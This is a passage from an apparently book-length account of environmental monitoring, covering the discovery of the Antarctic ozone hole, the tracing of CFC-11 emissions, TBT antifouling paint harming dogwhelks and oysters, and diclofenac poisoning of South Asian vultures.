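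Surveys can justify action before anyone has proved harm, because they can show that a persistent chemical has already reached polar bears and breast-fed babies. The urgency still depends on how toxic the chemical is, and much of the early evidence on PFAS toxicity was in company files. In 1975 Guy and Taves had measurements from the blood of 106 people but almost no information about what the compounds did to animals. 3M had results from animal studies, and Guy's call gave it his measurements as well.

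## Instrument records of the atmosphere: the Antarctic ozone hole

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Finding any PCBs or PFAS in an eagle or a bottle of plasma was notable because they were foreign substances, but ozone occurs naturally in the air, so scientists could recognise a loss only against a baseline. For Antarctica, the most useful baseline came from Halley, a British research station where observers had measured ozone since 1956.

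### How a Dobson spectrophotometer works

Halley's observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which the British physicist G. M. B. Dobson developed in 1924. It measures all the ozone in a column of air from the ground to the top of the atmosphere. Ozone absorbs some ultraviolet wavelengths strongly and others nearby much less. The observer points the instrument at the sun and compares the brightness of a strongly absorbed wavelength with that of a weakly absorbed one. The more ozone the light has passed through, the fainter the first is relative to the second. Haze dims both by nearly the same amount, so it has little effect on the comparison.

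Leaving aside a correction for light that the air itself scatters, the calculation is:

log₁₀(R₀ ÷ R) = k × m × X

R is the brightness of the strongly absorbed wavelength divided by that of the weakly absorbed one, measured at the ground, and R₀ is the same ratio above the atmosphere. X is the thickness in centimetres that the ozone would have as a pure layer at sea-level pressure and 0 °C. The factor m is the length of the sunlight's slanting path divided by that of a vertical one, and k depends on how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths.

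Scientists give the result in Dobson units, each equal to a hundredth of a millimetre of pure ozone. An ordinary reading of 300 units means a layer 3 millimetres thick. For one common pair of wavelengths, k is about 1.8. If the sun is low enough to make m equal 2, 300 units of ozone reduce the ratio to about a twelfth of R₀, and 200 units reduce it to about a fifth.

An observer on the ground has to infer R₀, and a 5 per cent error in it would make every reading in this example wrong by about 6 units. A change of instrument could then look like a change in the atmosphere. Farman, who directed the British ozone work, found inconsistencies of this kind between the instruments at Halley and at another British station. Before anyone knew of a decline in ozone there, he recalculated the readings since 1957 as consistent series, which he described in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey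 stations* (1977).

### Why Halley had a record

British scientists set up the ozone measurements for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of research on the earth and its atmosphere. They wanted to improve weather forecasts and test theories of how the air circulates. Ozone is useful for this because winds in the stratosphere carry it from place to place.

Dobson expected ozone at Halley to follow a seasonal cycle like the one at Spitsbergen in the Arctic, shifted by six months, but the readings for September and October 1956 were about 150 Dobson units lower than that. He suspected a mistake by the observer or a fault in the instrument until the same pattern returned a year later. Ozone stays low because the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds present in the Antarctic winter and well into spring, keeps out air from further north that is richer in ozone.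 When the vortex breaks up in November, ozone rises.

Some people later cited Dobson's surprise as proof that the ozone hole existed in 1956 and so could not be due to modern chemicals. The British Antarctic Survey, which runs Halley, answers them with monthly averages in Dobson units:

| Month | Expected from Spitsbergen | Normal at Halley, 1956–75 | Halley, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 440 | 300 | 172 |
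| September | 470 | 300 | 155 |
| October | 450 | 300 | 149 |
| November | 400 | 330 | 181 |
| December | 350 | 350 | 260 |
| January | 320 | 320 | 278 |

Dobson had discovered the natural difference between the second and third columns. The difference between the third and fourth columns is the ozone hole.

### What the models predicted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans because the gases are stable and not poisonous. Their stability also lets them drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone to form chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to react with more ozone.

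Free oxygen atoms are plentiful only high in the stratosphere, so modellers expected ozone loss there. According to *The Ozone Layer* (2001), a book on the philosophy of the subject, they expected the greatest loss over the tropics. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, say that scientists thought the loss would first appear near 40 kilometres. Little of the world's ozone lies that high, so they expected the global average for the whole column to fall by only about 1 per cent a decade, or 3 Dobson units in 300. Because ozone varies so much naturally and instruments are so hard to keep stable, they did not expect anyone to detect the change for at least ten years.

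These forecasts described a known hazard but missed a much larger ozone loss over Antarctica, caused by reactions that the models left out. They also influenced when in the year people looked for change. Farman and a colleague had found that Antarctic ozone varied least from year to year around the end of January, so a small drift should have been easiest to detect then. Nobody was searching the highly variable spring readings for a long-term change.

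### The decline at Halley

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 with a degree in physics and no background in meteorology. His job included checking years of handwritten ozone readings. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by the British research funding agency UKRI, describes how he prepared a display for a public open day. Newspapers were reporting fears that spray cans and Concorde, the supersonic airliner, would damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely and planned to reassure visitors by showing that the latest readings matched older ones, but the recent spring readings were lower.

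He worked through more of the backlog to see whether he had found just one odd year. A graph of the lowest spring values, averaged over eleven days to smooth out the effects of weather, convinced Farman that the decline was real. Brian Gardiner checked the quality of the data, and Farman worked on a chemical explanation.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the result in *Nature* in May 1985, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. October ozone at Halley had been about 300 Dobson units until the mid-1970s. It first fell below 200 in 1983, and by 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as before. The British Antarctic Survey puts the fall in average October values at around 3 per cent a year from 1976. That is about thirty times the rate modellers had forecast for the whole world.

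The paper plotted the decline alongside rising CFC concentrations, with the CFC scale upside down so that the two sets of points fell together. The graph was striking but weak evidence of cause, since many things rose steadily in those years. Weather records provided better evidence, because the circulation of the lower stratosphere seemed unchanged. If the winds were bringing in as much ozone as before, something was probably destroying it. The paper proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine.

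### An earlier report from Syowa

The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had already seen very low readings in 1982 at Syowa, on another part of the Antarctic coast. In his memoir, *南極オゾンホールとの出会い* (Chubachi, 1990), he explains that he had gone there to complete the yearly record. The sun there is too low for ordinary ozone readings between April and August, so he used moonlight. Until late August his readings were about 300 units, which seemed normal.

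On 4 September Chubachi managed to take a reading by sunlight, and it was 230 Dobson units. A moonlight reading that night was also low. He and a colleague inspected the instrument and found no fault. In October the readings fell to around 210, and at the end of the month they suddenly returned to normal.

Back in Japan, he compared his figures with the station's records up to 1981 and with readings from the American station at the South Pole, about 2,000 kilometres away. Both comparisons suggested that the low values were real, and the next team at Syowa measured low values again in 1983. He presented a poster at an ozone conference in Greece in September 1984. It was the only contribution on Antarctic ozone, and he remembers that it drew no particular response. Most delegates were discussing the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón.

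Chubachi reported the low ozone values before Farman's British team did, but he presented one unusual year from a station with a patchier record. Farman's team had a decline over several years and a possible cause. Chubachi stresses that the earlier Japanese readings mattered, because people would have taken the low values for normal if Japan had started measuring after 1982.

### Did NASA throw the readings away?

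Since 1978 NASA, the American space agency, had also been measuring Antarctic ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite. According to a popular story, which NASA disputed, the agency did not announce the hole first because its software rejected very low readings as errors, and it found the hole in its own data only after reading the British paper. The German statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing this from colleagues, none of whom could give him a source, so he asked NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) contains the reply from Richard McPeters, head of the agency's ozone processing team. McPeters traced the story to a mistaken answer that a colleague, not then involved in processing ozone data, had given on television.

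The satellite made about 50 million ozone measurements a year, some of them inevitably faulty. The software flagged any value below 180 units as unreliable but kept the reading. McPeters considered the limit reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

Bhartia and McPeters give a more technical reason for the flags. The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back into space by the atmosphere, and different distributions of ozone by height can produce much the same signal. To get a single answer, the software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone typically varies with height, which scientists had built largely from balloon and ground measurements. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them.

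The team later extended the range by extrapolation. For example, if a layer of air contained 40 units in the 250-unit profile and 30 in the 200-unit profile, they would assume it contained 20 in a 150-unit profile. Balloon flights showed that real profiles in the hole had a different shape in the lower stratosphere, but the resulting errors in total ozone were not large.

Slow computers and the lack of digital links delayed processing by nearly nine months, so the team did not process the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. They then noticed a sudden increase in flags over Antarctica. After ruling out an instrument failure, they checked the published figures from the South Pole station, which had agreed with Syowa in 1982. The station had reported about 300 units for October 1983, while the satellite had measured fewer than 180. The South Pole figures were wrong because the operator had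 set the Dobson instrument to the wrong wavelengths, but the instrument's owners did not report the mistake in print until 1986. The NASA team waited for the next spring's South Pole data, which supported the satellite readings, and in December 1984 submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August.

Pawan Bhartia and McPeters took part in these events and had a reputation to defend. The earlier letter is also by McPeters, so it is not independent confirmation. The two accounts agree on the main points and differ slightly on when the team noticed the flags (July 1984 in the letter, June in the later article). Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who had no part in the discovery but works for NASA, reviewed the evidence in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), after repeating the popular story himself. He dates the start of processing to August.

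Farman gave a less favourable account in an oral history that a reader quoted beneath Schmidt's article. He said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the data one October and that nobody was looking. He had no inside knowledge of NASA's work, but he also thought the agency had known of the problem by about January 1985, and he agreed that it had not deleted the readings. The conference summary is the best evidence, because its authors submitted it about five months before the British paper appeared. It shows that they had found the low values and believed them, but not how promptly they acted on the flags.

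### Where communication and checking failed

A lower limit is a sensible precaution against a single bad reading. Random errors should be scattered around the world and throughout the year, but these flags were concentrated over one continent in one season. A monthly count of flags by region would have made that obvious. According to McPeters, quality control did pick up the increase, so the limit itself probably caused little delay. The nine-month lag in processing caused more, and the search for a reliable second measurement took several months after that.

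Halley's ozone readings for October 1983 were low and correct, and NASA could have compared its own data with them. But the British did not send them to the Canadian archive that published ozone data from around the world, so NASA had only the faulty South Pole figures for comparison.

On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre in Virginia, reporting values of around 200 units and asking whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, while Goddard in Maryland handled the satellite data. Wallops replied in November that it had passed the letter to a scientist there. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that he contacted Goddard. In a comment on Schmidt's article, Shanklin says he also wrote to the American office that collected his stations' readings for comparison with satellites, and never heard back.

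Even if Shanklin had written to the right people in 1983, they could not have answered him, because Goddard had not yet processed the satellite data. A letter would have been useful in mid-1984, when the Goddard team needed a reason to doubt the ozone readings from the South Pole. The team also knew that an older satellite had recorded values near 200 Dobson units over Antarctica since 1970, so one low reading from Halley would not have surprised them. A decline over many years would have surprised them, but Shanklin's letter did not report one.

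### What the satellite and the ground station each contributed

The British paper described the sky above one station, so other scientists could not tell how far the loss extended. In August 1985, Bhartia presented satellite maps in Prague that showed very low ozone across all of Antarctica and no visible change at lower latitudes. The region of low ozone rotated and changed shape, and within two days in October 1983 it had stretched to the tip of South America. UKRI gives its area as 20 million square kilometres. Rowland called it a hole, and *The New York Times* printed a map in November 1985.

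Nimbus-7 went into orbit two years after ozone at Halley began to fall, so its maps could not show what had been normal before the decline. Halley had about twenty years of earlier readings. Some scientists suggested that the sun's eleven-year cycle had caused the loss. Shanklin points out that the satellite data were too short to rule this out, but that Halley's record covered more than one cycle and should have done so.

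Others thought that rising air was carrying ozone-poor air into the stratosphere. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) proposed a different explanation, which proved essentially right. In the Antarctic winter, temperatures in the ozone layer fall below −78 °C and thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into active forms, which destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the hole, and their measurements strongly supported the chlorine explanation. Identifying the cause had taken about two years from the British paper.

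### Would someone else have found it?

The British Antarctic Survey had considered ending Halley's ozone measurements in the early 1980s to save money, since nothing seemed to be changing. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in a 2015 analysis, cited by UKRI, that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery. That delay seems too long, because NASA had submitted its own finding before the British paper came out. *ozone hole 25 years* (2010), a blog post by a researcher who had interviewed many of the scientists, reports that most of them thought somebody would have noticed the hole sooner or later.

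Even a short delay might have mattered, since negotiations were under way and the latest models predicted almost no global ozone loss. Nobody can say how much the discovery contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Bhartia said in an interview that it ultimately led to the treaty (Hansen 2012, *Discovering the ozone hole*), but he and McPeters wrote in a 2018 article that it arguably had no direct influence on the signing. It also helped negotiators that manufacturers could make substitutes for CFCs.

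### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

After the treaty, scientists also measured CFCs to check that countries were complying with it. Production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010, except for small exempted uses. Atmospheric CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, should then have declined at a fairly predictable rate.

Scientists can estimate emissions of CFC-11 from how fast the amount in the atmosphere falls. In the early 2010s the atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes of the gas, which lasts about fifty years on average, so about 100,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. Scientists expected some emissions because old foam and refrigerators leak.

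In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north, though a change in the winds might have explained part of the slowdown. The researchers estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, and suspected unreported production.

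To find the source of the increase in global CFC-11 emissions, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which record brief peaks when the wind comes from a polluted area. They calculated where the air had been before each peak and used this to estimate emissions from each region. In 2019 they reported that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest, because much of the world has no station close enough to detect such peaks. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign organisation, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11.

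The Chinese government increased inspections and planned its own monitoring network. Two studies in *Nature* in 2021 found that by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise, and that emissions from eastern China had dropped sharply. Targeted monitoring worked well here because scientists knew which gas to measure and how fast it should decline, so even a modest departure from the expected rate exposed the problem. Ozone readings alone would hardly have done so, because the weather changes the size of the hole from year to year by much more than a few thousand tonnes of CFC-11 could.

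### Ozone monitoring in 2025 and 2026

The ozone layer over Antarctica is slowly recovering, and UKRI expects full recovery after 2070. Several satellites carry successors to the Nimbus-7 instruments, so the daily maps of total ozone seem fairly likely to continue.

Measurements that help explain changes in ozone are in more danger. NASA's Aura satellite, in orbit since 2004, has measured chlorine compounds and water vapour at different heights and is near the end of its life. Canada's SCISAT, which makes similar measurements, is a year older. Ross Salawitch of the University of Maryland and colleagues warned in 2025 of an approaching "data desert" because space agencies had not arranged full replacements. If they are right, scientists may soon be able to detect an unexpected loss of ozone but lack the measurements to establish its cause.

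The ground networks depend on annual budgets. In 2025 the White House proposed closing NOAA's research arm, which includes the laboratory that detected the CFC-11 anomaly. Congress continued to fund it for 2026.

The ice shelf under Halley has cracked, and the British Antarctic Survey has not kept staff there through the winter since 2017. Shanklin was at the station in January 2018, around when he was due to test an automated ozone instrument. Such an instrument can take readings in the crucial spring months, when there would otherwise be a gap in the record. Chubachi had warned in 1990 that important phenomena could go unnoticed with automation, because observers no longer handled the raw readings.

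## Field observation of animals: marine snails and South Asian vultures

The chemists who found PCBs and PFAS had measured a substance in animals without knowing what harm it did. Biologists who watch animals in the field often notice that something is wrong before they know the cause. Two well-documented cases of this concern snails on North Atlantic shores, beginning around 1970, and vultures in South Asia, beginning in the 1990s.

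### Antifouling paint and imposex

Barnacles, weed and slime on a ship's hull slow the ship and make it burn more fuel. According to the European Environment Agency, a layer of slime one millimetre thick slows a ship by about 15 per cent. Antifouling paint prevents this growth by slowly releasing a poison into the water around the hull. In the 1960s paint makers began adding tributyltin (TBT), a tin compound, to their copper-based paints. TBT worked better than copper, and paints containing it took a large share of the market during the 1970s.

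In *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, a chapter of the 2001 "Late lessons" report, Santillo, Johnston and Langston describe how badly people underestimated the compound's toxicity. Early research focused on doses that killed animals quickly, which suggested that TBT did harm only at concentrations of micrograms per litre. Biologists dissecting snails found the first signs of damage at much lower concentrations.

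In 1969 and 1970 S. J. M. Blaber examined dogwhelks, predatory snails of rocky shores, in Plymouth Sound in south-west England. Many females had grown a small penis behind the right tentacle. This affected 75 to 100 per cent of females on the shore below the Plymouth Laboratory, but only 20 to 38 per cent at Rum Bay, about two kilometres away. Around the same time, B. S. Smith found male organs on female mud snails near harbours on the American east coast, and in 1971 he named the condition "imposex". He had seen it in snails with and without parasites, so parasites could not be the general explanation.

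Neither man could identify the cause. Chemists did not yet have methods sensitive enough to measure TBT at the concentrations that affected snails. Smith returned to the question and reported in 1981 that imposex was most obvious near harbours and marinas. He tested many substances associated with marinas, including paints, disinfectant, detergent, leaded petrol and exhaust emissions. Only TBT compounds, or paints containing them, produced imposex. But he found no evidence that the condition stopped mud snails from breeding, so his work gave regulators no obvious reason to restrict TBT.

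### The oysters of Arcachon

Arcachon Bay, on the Atlantic coast of France, used to produce 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of oysters a year. Boat owners also kept about 7,500 vessels there in the mid-1970s and twice as many by the early 1980s. At the peak, the boats' paint released an estimated 8 kilograms of TBT into the bay each day.

Observers had seen imposex in the bay in 1970 in a snail called the oyster drill, which soon almost disappeared there. The snail eats oysters, so growers considered it a pest and its loss had no obvious economic cost. In the summer of 1976 the oysters spawned normally, but few larvae survived, and reproduction kept failing into the 1980s. Many adult oysters grew thick, deformed shells, some almost spherical, and growers could not sell them. By 1981 annual production had fallen to 3,000 tonnes. The European Environment Agency cites an estimate that TBT cost the bay's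 oyster industry 147 million dollars.

In 1982 France became the first country to ban TBT paint on vessels under 25 metres long. The government acted on the best evidence then linking the paint to the failures, four years before researchers published the first reliable survey of organic tin in the bay's water. Organic tin concentrations fell from 900 nanograms of tin per litre in 1983 to less than 100 by 1985, and to less than 10 in most of the bay by the late 1980s. Commercial oyster farming resumed in the mid-1980s. This recovery after the ban supported the diagnosis that the paint had caused the failures.

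### A survey of eighty shores

British researchers provided the most detailed evidence on wild snails. For *The Decline of the Gastropod Nucella lapillus around South-West England* (1986), Bryan, Gibbs and colleagues surveyed dogwhelks at more than eighty sites. At each site they tried to collect over thirty of the largest animals. They broke the shells in a vice, determined the sex of each snail and measured its penis, if it had one, against graph paper.

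Blaber had counted the share of females with imposex, but by 1984 that share was 100 per cent at most sites and no longer distinguished bad sites from worse ones. The researchers therefore compared the size of the organ in the two sexes. Its bulk increases with the cube of its length, so they defined the degree of imposex as:

(average female length ÷ average male length)³ × 100

If the females at a site average 2 millimetres and the males 4, the degree of imposex is 12.5 per cent.

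Most values were low on the north coast, which faces the open Atlantic and has few harbours. The average at Porth Joke, near Newquay, was 0.05 per cent. Values above 50 per cent were common on the south coast, where many sheltered harbours hold large numbers of boats, and the researchers found only two females there without a penis. To compare Plymouth with its past, they converted Blaber's counts to the new measure and got less than 5 per cent for the shore below the laboratory and less than 0.1 per cent for Rum Bay. By 1985 the figures had risen to 67 and 48 per cent. Four preserved females that had spent nine months in Plymouth Sound in 1935–36 had no male organs.

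The pattern suggested that boats were the cause, but harbours also receive sewage and industrial waste. An American study of six snail populations had linked imposex to copper, and possibly zinc. South-west England was a good place to test that idea because drainage from old mines pollutes parts of the coast with metals. Dogwhelks in St Ives Bay contained a lot of copper from this drainage, yet their degree of imposex was only 1 to 5 per cent. Of the seven metals that Bryan and colleagues measured, only tin increased with imposex. The American team had detected no tin, but their method could not measure less than 0.5 micrograms per gram of dry tissue, and most of the English snails contained less than that.

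### Transplants, tanks and painted shells

A correlation along a coast could still mislead if boats also released some other pollutant. To test this, the team moved more than 300 snails from St Agnes, where imposex was slight, to a shore beside marinas in Plymouth. The transplanted females accumulated tin and developed pronounced imposex. The researchers also moved affected snails from Penzance to the clean shore at Porth Joke, but the females' male organs had not shrunk after 57 days.

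The transplanted snails had been exposed to everything in the harbour water, so the researchers also tested TBT paint alone. They kept snails from Bude in a tank supplied with seawater that had flowed past a rod coated in the paint. They adjusted how deep the rod sat to keep the concentration near 20 nanograms of tin per litre. A second tank received seawater without the paint.

| Days | Degree of imposex, untreated seawater | Degree of imposex, water with paint |
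|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 31 | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| 91 | 5.8% | 27.5% |
| 120 | 4.6% | 40.6% |

The team estimated the lowest harmful concentration in the water from the amount of tin in the animals. Slightly affected snails contained about 0.1 micrograms per gram of dry tissue, so the researchers assumed that imposex began at about 0.05. They cautiously assumed that tissue holds 50,000 times as much tin as the same weight of water. Dividing 0.05 micrograms by 50,000 gives a millionth of a microgram per gram of water, or 1 nanogram per litre. This estimate depends on both assumptions, but it would explain why every population in the survey had some imposex.

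In *The Effects of Tributyltin (TBT) Accumulation on Adult Dog-Whelks, Nucella lapillus*, Bryan, Gibbs and colleagues (1987) tested TBT directly. They painted the shells of 300 snails with one of two TBT paints and another 150 with ordinary yacht enamel, then put them back on the shore. Imposex increased sharply in the snails painted with TBT but not in those painted with enamel. Unpainted snails within a few metres of the TBT group were also affected, so the researchers had to collect their controls more than 100 metres away. In a later trial, a copper-based antifouling paint had no effect.

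The 1987 experiments also exposed snails to average concentrations of 3.4, 18.7 and 107 nanograms of tin per litre for eight to fourteen months. Imposex increased at all three concentrations. Adults became sterile only after at least a year at the highest concentration, but growing juveniles could become sterile at a few nanograms per litre. In cleaner water, the snails took roughly 50 to 100 days or more to lose half their TBT, but imposex did not recede.

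### How imposex reduced the population

*Reproductive Failure in Populations of the Dog-Whelk, Nucella Lapillus, Caused by Imposex* (Gibbs and Bryan, 1986) explained why imposex was so damaging in dogwhelks. Females also grow a vas deferens, the duct that carries sperm in males. In severe cases its tissue blocks the opening through which the female lays her egg capsules. The capsules build up inside her and may kill her.

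Part of the evidence that dogwhelk numbers had fallen came from a study of variation in their shell shape. In the early 1970s J. H. Crothers had collected dogwhelks around the coast, usually taking 100 from each site. He did not record how dense the populations were, but a site where he could collect 100 must have had plenty. Bryan's team searched three of his sites in the Fal Estuary twice in 1985 and found 20 animals in all. Populations seemed to be declining along at least 100 kilometres of rocky coast. Most of the remaining snails were old, which suggested that the snails were failing to breed rather than dying at a higher rate. Crothers later reported that by July 1988 dogwhelks had apparently disappeared from some shores in Milford Haven, in Wales, where they had been common.

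Dogwhelks were an unusually good species for noticing this. Many marine snails have larvae that drift in the sea, so young from a clean coast can replace those that a polluted population fails to produce. But young dogwhelks hatch on the shore where their mother laid the eggs, and few arrive from elsewhere. In 1988, *Sex Change in the Female Dog-Whelk, Nucella Lapillus, Induced by Tributyltin*, by Gibbs, Pascoe and Burt, reported that researchers knew of imposex in over thirty species but had so far shown serious harm only in dogwhelks. The review *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* reports that TBT harms more than 200 mollusc species.

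### From national bans to a convention

The United Kingdom restricted sales of TBT paint in 1985 and set a target of no more than 20 nanograms of TBT per litre of water. Santillo and colleagues report that female dogwhelks become sterile at 3 to 5 nanograms per litre, so water that met the target could still contain at least four times the concentration that sterilises them. In May 1987 the government banned retail sales for boats under 25 metres. The United States followed in 1988, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 1989.

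These bans exempted large ships, on the argument that they spent most of their time far from shore. But large ships also visit ports and need cleaning, and researchers estimated that washing down one naval frigate released about 100 grams of dissolved TBT, or nearly a kilogram including flakes of paint. In 1994 biologists reported imposex in whelks from the open North Sea, where it increased with the density of shipping. In 2001 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a convention to end new applications of TBT paint by 2003 and have old coatings removed or sealed by 2008. The convention came into force in September 2008.

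The dogwhelk test was simple enough to make checking the results practical. In *Imposex in the dogwhelk (Nucella lapillus)*, Nicolaus and Barry (2015) analysed surveys from England and Wales that graded the growth of the male duct in stages. Between 1997 and 2010 the average stage at the same 56 sites fell from 2.89 to 0.42. Of 88 sites surveyed at least twice between 1997 and 2014, 65 improved significantly and one worsened significantly. In 2014 surveyors returned to 18 sites, mainly ones that had given cause for concern, and two still exceeded the threshold for likely harm, probably because old TBT remains in the sediment. Dogwhelks had vanished from the Bill of Portland by 1997, but surveyors found them there again from 2007.

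The replacement paints also caused problems, because many contained weedkillers and other "booster biocides". In the early 1990s, chemists surveying farm herbicides on the French Riviera found one of these biocides, Irgarol 1051, at up to 1,700 nanograms per litre. They were not looking for antifouling chemicals, but the analysis they used for farm herbicides also detects Irgarol.

### Vultures disappear from Keoladeo

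Vultures were once so common in India that nobody had much reason to count them. Many Indian farmers do not eat cattle, and when an animal died they left the carcass for vultures, which could strip it in less than an hour. The three species in this case are the white-rumped, Indian and slender-billed vultures, all of the genus *Gyps*.

Vibhu Prakash, a biologist with the Bombay Natural History Society, studied birds of prey in the 1980s at Keoladeo National Park in Rajasthan. He counted 353 nesting pairs of white-rumped vultures. When he returned in 1996, he found fewer than half as many, and dead birds lay under the trees or hung in the branches. Within a few years, no pairs nested in the park. Prakash published the counts in 1999.

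Surveys across India showed that the decline was not confined to one park, which made a local cause unlikely. The society had surveyed birds of prey from roads in and around protected areas in 1991–93. When teams drove the same routes again in 2000, they found that *Gyps* vultures had declined by more than 90 per cent. Later surveys showed that white-rumped vultures fell by an average of about 44 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, and the other two species together by about 16 per cent a year. By 2007 the surveyors were seeing about one white-rumped vulture for every thousand seen in the early 1990s.

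### Why researchers suspected an infection

Andrew Cunningham of the Zoological Society of London, Prakash and colleagues argued in *Animal Conservation* in 2003 that an infectious disease was the most likely cause of the decline. They had good reasons. Food was still plentiful, and the birds were dying inside protected parks as well as outside. Vultures of all ages were affected. Sick birds sat with their heads hanging for long periods before they died, and post-mortem examinations found inflammation that might indicate a virus. Other scavengers at the same carcasses seemed healthy, which was consistent with a disease that infected only *Gyps* vultures. A new virus could also explain the speed of the decline, because the birds feed and roost in crowds.

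A poison seemed less likely because the losses were so widespread. Pesticides and industrial waste vary from one district to another, so researchers would have expected a poison to leave some colonies healthy. With TBT, the best clue had come from comparing clean and polluted shores a few kilometres apart. The vulture researchers had hardly any unaffected colonies for comparison, so they had to look for the cause inside the birds.

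### Diclofenac in the kidneys

Lindsay Oaks, a veterinary microbiologist at Washington State University, and an international team studied vulture colonies in Pakistan's Punjab from 2000. They reported in *Nature* in 2004 that 85 per cent of 259 dead white-rumped vultures had visceral gout, a chalky coating of uric acid on the internal organs. It forms when the kidneys stop removing uric acid from the blood, so the team had to find out why the birds' kidneys were failing.

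Tests for heavy metals, pesticides, and viruses and bacteria that damage kidneys did not identify the cause. Vultures ate mostly dead livestock, so the researchers asked local veterinarians and drug sellers which medicines farmers used. Diclofenac, a painkiller long used in human medicine, met their criteria: it was widely sold for livestock, it could damage kidneys, and it remained active when swallowed.

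The team measured diclofenac in the kidneys of 38 of the dead birds. All 25 with gout had residues, and none of the 13 that had died of other causes did. Sick birds might have retained a drug that healthy birds excreted, so the researchers gave diclofenac to captive vultures that were too injured to release. Three of the four birds that received it directly died with gout. The team also treated buffalo and goats with a normal veterinary dose, slaughtered them and fed the meat to 20 vultures, 13 of which died. These birds had the same kidney damage as the wild ones and similar residues.

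### How few carcasses it takes

Diclofenac residues leave a cow's body within days, so a carcass was dangerous to vultures only if the animal had died soon after treatment. Some scientists doubted there were enough such carcasses to destroy the vulture populations of a subcontinent. In the *Journal of Applied Ecology* in 2004, Rhys Green of the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and the University of Cambridge and his colleagues calculated what proportion of carcasses would have to be contaminated to cause the decline.

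Their model included breeding and natural deaths, but a simpler version gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that a vulture eats a large meal every *F* days and that a proportion *C* of carcasses contain a lethal dose. The bird has 365 ÷ *F* meals a year, and its chance of surviving all of them is:

(1 − C)^(365 ÷ F)

White-rumped vultures in India were declining by about 48 per cent a year. If poisoning caused the whole decline, a bird's chance of getting through a year without eating a lethal carcass was 0.52. A bird that feeds every three days eats about 122 meals a year, so about 0.54 per cent of carcasses, or one in 190, would have to be lethal to cause that decline. The proportion would be lower if the decline were slower or the birds fed more often. Green's team put the range at between one carcass in 760 and one in 130.

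The researchers also checked whether enough of the dead birds had gout to explain the decline. If 10 of every 100 adults normally die in a year but 50 are dying, 40 of those 50 deaths, or 80 per cent, need an extra cause. In Pakistan, 85 per cent of the dead birds had gout, so diclofenac could explain the decline without a disease, although smaller contributions from other causes remained possible. Chemists later tested livers from more than 1,800 livestock carcasses collected in India in 2004 and 2005. They found diclofenac in about a tenth, so contaminated carcasses were not scarce, though many of the residues were too low to kill.

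### Bans, substitute drugs and the remaining birds

India, Nepal and Pakistan banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006, and Bangladesh in 2010. Farmers needed another painkiller, so Gerry Swan of the University of Pretoria and colleagues tested meloxicam, first on a more common African vulture and then on the threatened Asian species. They reported in 2006 that it was safe even at doses higher than a wild bird was likely to eat. Tolfenamic acid later passed similar tests.

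Diclofenac for human use remained legal, and some farmers bought it for their animals in large vials better suited to cattle than to people. Surveyors posing as customers found it in more than a third of the Indian pharmacies they visited several years after the ban. In 2015 the Indian government limited human injections to small single-dose vials. Other livestock painkillers have also proved dangerous to vultures. Ketoprofen killed vultures in experiments, and cattle convert aceclofenac into diclofenac. India banned both drugs for animals in 2023, 17 years after the first ban, and later banned nimesulide.

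The collapse has slowed or stopped, but most of the birds have not returned. Prakash and colleagues estimated from the 2015 road survey that India had about 6,000 white-rumped, 12,000 Indian and 1,000 slender-billed vultures. A survey in 2022 found no clear national recovery. White-rumped vultures have increased in Nepal, where conservationists combined the ban with drug-free feeding sites and work with local pharmacies. The forest department of Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India, counted nearly 13,000 vultures in 2025, up from about 8,400 in 2019. The increase is encouraging, but the total includes winter visitors from further north and species that the drug affected less, and more thorough searching may account for part of the rise.

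### Did people die because the vultures had gone?

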